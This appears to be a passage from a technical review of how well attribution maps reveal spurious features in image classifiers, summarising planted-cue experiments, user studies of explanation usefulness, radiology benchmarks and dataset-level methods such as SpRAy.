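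The experiments also used only one basic type of convolutional network per study and the default settings of five methods. They left out plain gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which don't multiply by pixel values in the same way. The researchers didn't measure the animals' scores either, so a dog's face may have stood out even more than the watermark in some maps.

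## Whether attribution maps reveal a spurious feature planted on purpose

An attribution map can highlight a watermark even when the network has learned no link between watermarks and labels, as Clark and colleagues found with cats and dogs. To test whether maps expose real reliance on a spurious feature, researchers plant the feature themselves:

1. Add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class.
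2. Add or remove the cue in test images, and check that the predictions follow it.
3. Compute attribution maps and see whether they mark the cue.

The second step matters because a network can ignore a planted cue. If it already recognises a disease well, it may learn nothing from the tag, and a map that does not highlight the tag would then be correct.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

An early test of this kind had encouraging results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network could also tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

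The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and left the animal blank. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. With a second ideal map, based on each method's own map of the empty scene, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This comparison is easier to score well on because it mainly tests whether the background's scores stay the same when an animal appears.

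Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that the ideal map might be wrong. They trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. A faithful map could therefore mark the animal too. Even a map that marks only the background leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the network might be using that outline.

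They solved this by giving photographs of two similar bird species random labels, which made the original content useless for predicting the label. They then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. A classifier that ignores the watermark will be right no more than half the time on average, so high accuracy proves that it uses the watermark.

A fair test must also allow for a network that uses the absence of a cue. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A network could recognise the second class by the empty space at the top, and a faithful map would mark that space. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted as correct every area where an alteration could appear.

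### How visible the cue is

Zhou and colleagues tried five alterations: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noise. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and 70% of these reached more than 95% accuracy. For those networks, they measured how much of each map's total score fell on the altered area:

share = sum of |score| in the altered area / sum of |score| in the whole image

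The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. Gradient SHAP did best, averaging 69% for areas that covered 40% of the picture. A map of random numbers would average 40% for the same areas.

This measure is strict. If a watermark covers 5% of a picture and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, its share of the total score is only 34%, although anyone looking at the map would notice it.

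The researchers then varied the visibility of each alteration without moving it, using font sizes from 7 to 15 pixels for watermarks. The labels were still random, so an accurate network had to be using even the faintest version. Gradient SHAP gave watermarks a larger share of the attribution as they became more visible, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. The methods also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead people about why the network chose the class without watermarks.

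In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the birds predict the label some of the time, by keeping each photograph's true label with probability r. Shapley values then set a minimum for the cue's share. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 with no information, 1 with the cue alone, at most r with the birds alone, and 1 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the cue and the birds can be revealed, the cue adds at least

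½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = 0.75 − r/2

to the accuracy. The total gain is 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 1.5 − r. If r is 0.7, for example, at least 80% of the score should fall on the cue. Gradient SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as one would expect, but it showed no such trend for the other alterations, even though it is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found a sharper contrast between visible and faint cues. They used X-rays of hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they linked one class to one of three cues:

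- **Tag:** a hospital tag with the letters "MGH".
- **Stripe:** a pair of vertical stripes.
- **Blur:** a blurred background.

The test for whether a network used the cue was to add it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that then move to the cue's class. For example, if adding a tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays to the tag's class, the score is 0.9. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those with a score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues counted as normal.

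The researchers compared maps from these networks in several ways, again using SSIM:

- **Known cue:** They compared a spurious network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** They compared a spurious network's map with a normal network's map of an image without the cue. A high value means that the maps give no warning.
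- **False alarm:** They compared a normal network's map of an image containing the cue with the same ideal map. A high value is bad, because this network does not rely on the cue.

The table shows the results for hands and dogs. The researchers call similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

| Comparison | Cue | Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
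|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | Hands | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | Tag | Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Known cue | Blur | Hands | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Known cue | Blur | Dogs | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Unknown cue | Tag | Hands | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown cue | Tag | Dogs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | Hands | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
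| False alarm | Tag | Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps showed the tag and the stripes fairly well but hardly showed the blur. Part of the difference may come from the ideal map for blur, which marks the whole background. A network could recognise blur from a few soft edges, and a faithful map would then mark only those edges.

The figures for blur are also uncertain. Another table in the paper's appendix gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

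### False alarms

On photographs of dogs, the maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map almost as closely as those of spurious networks did. With plain gradients, the similarity was higher for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). Here too, a highlighted cue is weak evidence that the network relies on it. The difference was larger on hand X-rays, especially for Guided Backpropagation, where the similarity was 0.81 for spurious networks and 0.61 for normal ones.

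Some of these false alarms may arise because masked images are unlike the ones the networks were trained on, which can change the networks' outputs. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attribution method based on removing pixels can identify the informative pixels only if the network is robust to the removal of the others. They therefore retrain the network to be less sensitive to their removal before explaining it.

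### How much of the picture the cue covers

The size and shape of a cue also affect whether a map shows it. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from CheXpert. They planted a small tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and on none of the negative ones.

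The test images had the same proportion of cues, so the classifiers seemed to improve as the proportion rose. At 100%, their AUROC was almost perfect.

The researchers measured how much of the cue was among the 10% of pixels with the highest scores:

sensitivity = cue pixels in the top 10% / all cue pixels

They used only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the cue. This is a stronger check than a network's average spurious score because it confirms that the cue affected the prediction for each image.

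Sun and colleagues tested five attribution methods on a ResNet-50, including a version of SHAP that scores whole regions. SHAP detected tags extremely well but had trouble with the vertical lines. They suggest this is because a small tag is more likely to fit completely inside one of SHAP's regions. The measure also limits the score a large cue can get. If an obstruction covers 20% of the image, at most half of it can be in the top 10%, so even a perfect map would have a sensitivity of 0.5.

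Guided Backpropagation had about the same sensitivity whether or not the cue had been in the training data. The researchers took this as a failure, since an ideal method should have zero sensitivity for a network that never saw the cue in training. But they chose images on which the cue changed the prediction, so a faithful map might mark the cue even for that network.

Attri-Net, a classifier that generates a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on the maps, gave the most balanced results. Only its maps showed the vertical lines in a way people could easily interpret. However, Attri-Net and the ResNet-50 are different classifiers, so some of the difference in results may come from what each network learned.

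A test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) shows how much the size of a cue can affect an attribution method's score. Casper and colleagues planted triggers in ImageNet classifiers, which are patterns that make the network predict a class chosen by the attacker. They scored 16 attribution methods by the average difference between each map and a correct one, which had a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

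Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but almost all usually did worse than a blank map of zeros. Only one, a simple method by Zeiler and Fergus from a decade earlier, consistently beat the blank map.

A map can have a larger average error than a blank one and still reveal the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels, so its average error is 0.05. A map with a score of 1 on the whole trigger and 0.06 everywhere else has a larger average error, 0.95 × 0.06, or 0.057, although the trigger would be unmistakable. A map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else, however, would have a smaller error than the blank one.

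### Cues that nobody is looking for

In practice, people would like attribution maps to reveal spurious features they have never thought of. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from their experiments with tags, stripes and blur that maps can't do this reliably. They based this on the comparison for unknown cues, which used images without the cue.

In the experiments with tags, the Guided Backpropagation maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75, which supports the conclusion. For the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by the researchers' own standard. If high similarity means that the maps give no warning, these low values seem to suggest that the maps from the other three methods do give one.

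The values are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. A similarity of 0.37 would be a clear warning if two normal networks trained from different random starting points scored 0.8, but not if they also scored 0.37. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, enough to calculate this baseline, but the paper doesn't report it.

A simpler reason to expect maps to fail here is that a map cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture. But a developer can usually look at the training images, and in this case many of them had tags. Someone who has never thought about hospital tags might still notice one if many maps highlight it. The comparison does not test this because it leaves out all images with the cue.

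Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did include a baseline. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, and compared them with 24 altered networks. For each image, they calculated an anomaly score:

A = average distance from the altered network's map to the normal maps / average distance between the normal maps

The distance measure was LPIPS, which compares pictures using a neural network's internal features and agrees fairly well with people's judgements of similarity. A method counted as detecting an altered network if that network's average anomaly score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images was higher than every normal network's.

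All the methods detected networks trained on very noisy or repainted images. But these networks were also much less accurate on ordinary images, so an accuracy test would be enough to show that something was wrong. The table shows how many networks with subtler changes each method detected.

| Change | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number printed on some or all training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
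| Planted trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients detected all four networks that had learned from printed class numbers, even though the test images had no such numbers. This is evidence that maps of images without the cue can sometimes give a warning. But the warning shows only that a network is unusual, not why. It also requires a dozen normal networks for comparison, and a developer who had those could probably use one of them instead.

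Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether anomaly scores were higher for images on which an altered network behaves differently, such as those with a printed number. All three methods in the table reached an AUROC of at least 94% for planted triggers. For printed numbers, Guided Backpropagation reached 69% to 80%, but Grad-CAM reached only 53% to 55%.

Integrated Gradients reached 77% to 85% for three of the four networks trained on images with printed numbers. It reached only 42% for the fourth, whose training images all had a number. This surprised the researchers, but since the network was trained without ordinary images, its maps of them were probably unusual too.

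### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people would reject a network that relied on a planted cue. In the user study for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 participants imagined testing dog-breed classifiers for a company. They saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

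A normal network received median ratings of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A network that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the second network's maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some still recommended it. They rejected a network trained with wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

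The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested two other kinds of explanation:

- **TCAV** measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". It does this by finding a direction in the network's internal values that separates images with the concept from others, and measuring how the class's logit changes along it.
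- **Training-point ranking** shows the training images that had the most influence on a prediction.

The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
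| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they seem to have raised some doubts. The warning did not lower the rating further. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the network.

TCAV can measure reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for it. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the spurious features, TCAV detected tags and stripes but not blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the spurious and normal networks had similar results. Training-point ranking had the same limitation, since users had to choose a test image with a tag to learn that the most influential training images also had tags.

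### Several objects and busier backgrounds

A tag or background can determine a prediction by itself, but a network may also use one object only when another is present. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, created images that let them control this dependence. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels).

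The researchers trained networks to follow seven rules. Two rules depended on a single object, such as answering 1 if the large box was present and 0 otherwise. The other five depended on several objects. In one of these, if the large box was present, the answer depended on whether the small box was also present. If the large box was absent, the answer depended on the letter. To check that the networks had learned the rules, they tested the networks on every combination of objects for which the rule gave an answer, and accuracy was at least 90% each time.

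They then tested ten attribution methods, some in several versions. A map succeeded if more than half of its total score fell on the objects that mattered. When a single object mattered, most methods passed on average, but gradients, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Scores dropped when the picture contained irrelevant objects, even though the rule stayed the same.

All the methods did worse with the more complex rules. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination of objects for a rule, and it did so for just one of the five rules. Under the rule described above, 13 of the 15 versions scored lowest on pictures with the large box, the letter B and no small box. The letter doesn't matter in these pictures, but most maps marked it more strongly than the large box. The answer also depends on the absence of the small box, which is hard for any map to show.

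Kim and colleagues then replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. The objects and rules stayed the same, so this test isolates the effect of image complexity better than the pixel-removal studies do. Every method's worst scores were far below the threshold, even when only one object mattered.

But two features of the test exaggerate the effect:

- **Black pixels:** As on MNIST, a plain black background helps Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and basic LRP, which give it a score of zero regardless of what the network uses.
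- **Small objects:** The large box has only 100 of the image's 4,096 pixels. To receive half of the total score, its pixels must score on average 40 times as high as the rest. Weak noise across a photograph can make a map fail even if the box stands out clearly.

Random noise in the background also lowered the scores, so the decline can occur without realistic scenery. The experiment shows that a busier background can make maps less concentrated on the right object, but it doesn't show how often a person would miss that object.

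### Correcting the map

If attribution maps reliably showed when a network uses the wrong features, training the network to produce better maps should also make it work better on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), using masks that marked the relevant part of each image.

The first experiment used artificial pictures of one or two crosses, with a box in one corner that indicated the class during training. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUROC of 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of images from different classes wrongly. Training methods that used the masks shifted the attribution maps away from the box and improved the predictions, and networks with better maps generally had better AUROCs.

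The next two tasks used real X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. In the first, networks had to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the positive training images came from one of two collections. In the second, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images were taken from one direction, either through the front or the back of the chest. The test images reversed these links.

They compared several ways to use the masks, including:

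- **Masked training** scrambles the pixels outside the mask during training.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal values for the original image and for a copy with those pixels scrambled.
- **GradMask** penalises gradients outside the mask.

The table shows the AUROC on test images and the overlap between the gradient map and the mask. Overlap is the area marked by both divided by the area marked by at least one, so 1 is a perfect match. The figures are averages over ten random starting points.

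| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps overlapped slightly less with the areas that experts had marked. GradMask had the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, masked training had the highest average AUROC, although its results varied a lot between starting points, and it did not improve the overlap. Overlap and AUROC were not reliably linked on the X-rays for maps from Integrated Gradients or occlusion either.

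When there was no misleading link between the disease and the source of the images, ActDiff lowered the AUROC for detecting enlarged hearts to 0.63, from 0.93 with ordinary training. Using such a correction therefore requires some confidence that the network is relying on the wrong features.

The masks may partly explain the weak connection between maps and performance. For enlarged hearts, the mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, so a map could overlap well with it without marking the heart. Viviano and colleagues also note that misleading features can lie inside a mask, where none of the methods would remove them. They used small datasets with extreme shifts between training and test images, and caution that the relationship might be stronger in other settings.

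Their results also suggest that some spurious features have no particular location. X-rays taken from the front of the chest differ from those taken from the back across the lungs, shoulders and torso. A network could recognise the direction from any of these areas, including the lungs, where a doctor would look for pneumonia. Its attribution map could then highlight the lungs even though the network was using the direction of the X-ray instead of signs of disease.

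## Attribution maps and human judgement

A doctor could misread even a faithful map, as in the X-ray example above. A map's faithfulness is separate from its usefulness, which depends on what people learn from it. A list of all the network's weights would be a completely faithful explanation that nobody could use, while a simple map may be easy to understand but wrong.

One way to measure the usefulness of attribution maps is to test whether people who have seen them can predict the network's answers on new images better than people who haven't. This is more informative than asking people whether they like the maps, because they can find a map convincing and still misjudge what the network will do.

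### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 online participants. They compared six attribution methods on three tasks, each with two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves:** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The inventors of LIME had used the same case to show that explanations can expose a spurious feature.
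- **Leaves:** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. Participants, who were not botanists, had to discover which finer details it used, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Foxes:** A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and participants had to work out when.

About 240 people per task passed the screening, roughly 30 for each method and each of two comparison groups. One comparison group saw no maps, and the other saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each image, made without the classifier. The second group was included in case seeing any map makes people pay more attention.

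Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, since a map could give the answer away. They did this three times with different images. In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so someone who always named the correct animal would score 50%.

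The usefulness score is

usefulness = average accuracy with maps / average accuracy without maps

For example, participants averaged 82.5% on huskies and wolves with Grad-CAM and 61.6% without maps, so Grad-CAM's score is 1.34. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant improvement over having no maps.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching parts, ignoring the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
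| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on two tasks, and nothing helped on the foxes. The differences between groups on the foxes could be due to chance, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.90 doesn't show that it misled people.

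The scores for different tasks are not directly comparable. Participants without maps already predicted 75.2% of the answers for leaves, so even perfect predictions would score only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for huskies and wolves.

Plain gradients were among the least useful methods on huskies and wolves but among the most useful on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features. Gradient maps break up a large snowy background into scattered dots, while Grad-CAM and occlusion are too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. By the third round on leaves, however, participants with gradient maps and those with Grad-CAM were equally accurate, at 82.4%.

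### Knowing where but not what

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why maps failed on the foxes, one of which was that the maps were less faithful. But none of the three faithfulness scores they tried (deletion, insertion and μ-fidelity) predicted usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. The sample is small, with six methods per task, and the scores are themselves unreliable measures of faithfulness. The result is a good reason not to choose an explanation method for human users by its deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

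Another possibility was that the maps were too complicated. The researchers estimated each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were not noticeably more complicated than the others.

They favoured the explanation that attribution maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not what it detects there. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, shape or colour matters. If the maps for both species mark the ears, a participant learns little about how to predict the answer.

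To test this, they cut out the highest-scoring parts of images from both classes and measured how similar they looked, using 1 minus the LPIPS distance. Depending on the attribution method, the similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. These results fit the explanation, but those for leaves fit it less well, because Integrated Gradients still helped significantly there despite a similarity of 0.41, as high as any method's on foxes.

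Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *CRAFT*, giving participants some of the missing information. Their method finds recurring patterns in a network's internal values, illustrates each with pieces of images, and maps where it appears in a photograph. On the same three tasks, the method scored 1.53, 1.15 and 0.87. Participants correctly predicted 94.5% of the network's answers on huskies and wolves, but 52.2% on foxes, about the same as guessing.

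Showing people what the network detects helped a lot when the network used the background, but did not help on the task where attribution maps had failed. One reason may be that the network follows no simple rule when it confuses the two foxes, or at least none that people can learn from 15 examples.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

People often want to know whether to accept a particular prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 participants photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence for each, and asked whether each label was correct. About half saw a variety of ImageNet classes, and the rest saw only dog breeds.

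Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. Others saw either a map of the main object, made by a program that did not use the classifier, or the three training images of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the photograph. The table shows the percentage of labels that participants judged correctly.

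| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, similar images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, both similar images and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging labels. Few participants could tell related breeds apart, so three pictures of a nearly identical breed could make a wrong label look right.

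The network misclassified two thirds of the test images, half of them because the researchers had altered the pixels to mislead it. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match the usual mix, maps looked more useful on ImageNet. People with maps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a simple rule that accepts any label above a certain confidence, while people without maps had about half that advantage. But people shown the map that ignored the classifier also beat the rule by an amount in this range. The maps may therefore have helped by directing people to the object, without explaining anything about the network.

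On dog breeds, the simple rule was right 81.14% of the time. People shown attribution maps did worse than the rule, while people shown similar images did slightly better, at 82.88%.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations make people too trusting, in 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. When participants saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions on ImageNet, but also 55.2% of the incorrect ones. On photographs of bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

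In a harder version, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to choose the one for the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that people could not rely on their own knowledge. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Images | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

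People would most need the maps when the network was wrong, but in those cases the maps barely helped them find the correct class.

Kim and colleagues also tested three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret, and participants believed 54% to 64% of the classifiers' incorrect predictions. Two of the classifiers compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the values these two classifiers use for the comparison, so the test may have been unfair to them.

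### Easy and hard images

In these studies, maps did not consistently help more with easy images than with hard ones. They were most useful on photographs of huskies and wolves and useless on photographs of foxes, which are about as complex. In HIVE, people chose the correct Grad-CAM map more often for bird species than for ImageNet classes, although most people find bird species harder to recognise.

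Whether attribution maps help people seems to depend more on the purpose of the task than on its difficulty. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps. They helped most consistently when people were looking for biases or faults in a classifier. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether the task was easy or hard, and they did not help people understand why a network confused similar classes.

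Müller counted how many studies reported an effect, not how large it was, and found little evidence on how the images themselves affect the results. Adebayo and colleagues found in a study with 200 participants that the benefit of attribution maps can be modest even for finding biases. The husky classifier was an especially favourable case, because snow covers a large area and anyone can recognise it.

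### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers often judge attribution maps by whether they mark the same area as an expert would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) did this for ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how closely experts agree.

Of the seven attribution methods they tested, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but its overlap with them was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, though it did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings.

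The most striking result was for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's highest-scoring pixel lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have relied on something else, such as other signs of serious illness, or the map may have been too coarse. Grad-CAM used a 14 by 14 grid for an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels wide, much wider than a thin tube.

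Saporta and colleagues point out that poor agreement with experts has three possible causes:

- The network uses the wrong features and the map correctly shows this.
- The network uses the right features but the map is wrong.
- Both the network and the map are wrong.

In the first case, the map works as it should, and changing it to raise its score would make it worse. In the second, a hospital might reject a good network because its attribution map is bad.

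Good agreement doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the network either, since a map that mostly follows outlines could mark an enlarged heart regardless of what the network used. The comparison can still show whether a map is accurate enough to help a doctor locate a disease.

### Studies of newer methods

Many recent user studies have a similar problem. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named ImageNet objects from maps and partly masked photographs, then chose the clearest map. They were told to prefer maps that accurately marked the relevant pixels. A faithful map of the husky classifier would probably do badly on this test, because it would mark the snow.

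Other studies test whether people understand the explanation itself. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps of photographs with several objects and said which object the model was focusing on. *ConEx* (2026) and *FaCT* (2025) study methods that, like CRAFT, explain a network through recurring patterns. *ConEx* asked 58 participants to match and describe the patterns, and *FaCT* asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable they were. Understanding a pattern is probably necessary for predicting a network's answers, but CRAFT's results on the foxes suggest that it isn't enough.

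*DEXTER* (2025) addresses spurious features more directly. Its method generates a report on a classifier's biases, and 100 online workers rated how well the reports reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias the researchers had planted. Their ratings still don't show whether readers could predict which images the classifier would get wrong.

Researchers have also tried using language models in place of human participants, because studies with people are hard to scale. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict a classifier's answers without using the explanations, so its success may reveal little about how useful the explanations are. According to Kim and colleagues, the time and expertise needed to design a good study with people are a greater obstacle than the cost. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 per method on each task, and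 one of the Grad-CAM studies in HIVE cost $70.

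## Finding spurious features across a whole dataset

An attribution map covers one image, so it doesn't show how many predictions a highlighted watermark affects. Researchers have therefore developed methods that compare many images or examine the network's internal features. These methods produce a list of candidate features, and people then have to test whether the network relies on each one.

### Clusters of attribution maps

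Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method starts with a trained classifier and a set of images, and produces clusters of similar attribution maps:

1. Compute a map for every image, using LRP or a related method, and shrink the maps if they are large.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of maps h_i and h_j, for instance as s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Set it to zero for maps that are not near neighbours.
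3. Compute the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities and D contains each map's total similarity to the others.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per map, so every map gets k new coordinates.
5. Cluster the maps by these coordinates, or plot them and look for clusters by eye.

Suppose there are four maps, with a similarity of 1 between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4, and a similarity of 0 between all other pairs. Multiplying L by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives only zeros, so both are eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 0. Their entries give maps 1 and 2 the coordinates (1, 0), and maps 3 and 4 the coordinates (0, 1). Real maps don't separate so neatly, but similar ones still end up close together.

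This is useful for cases like the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. Maps for horse images without the tag may look sensible, so someone checking only a few maps could miss the problem. A cluster of maps that all highlight the same corner is much harder to overlook.

The clusters show that maps differ, but not why. Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a watermark regardless of how the network was trained. SpRAy might then separate images with a watermark from those without one even if the network had learned nothing from the watermark.

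SpRAy doesn't need every map to be accurate. Delzer and Bender found that maps of faces could look sensible but cluster badly, while less attractive maps of simple artificial images clustered well. They suggest that the maps mainly need to be consistent within a group and different between groups. SpRAy can also use attribution scores from a deeper layer, which helps when two cues, such as a texture and a colour cast, cover the same pixels.

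### Internal features labelled by people

Most image classifiers compute each logit as a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it. Each value is an internal feature, which might respond to fur, petals or a mountain. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) had people label such features for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, extending an earlier dataset that covered 232.

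For each class, they took the five features of an adversarially robust network that best predicted it. Five online workers then saw a description of the class, the five images in which the feature was strongest, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the images edited to strengthen it. The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious for that class if at least three of them chose a separate object or the background.

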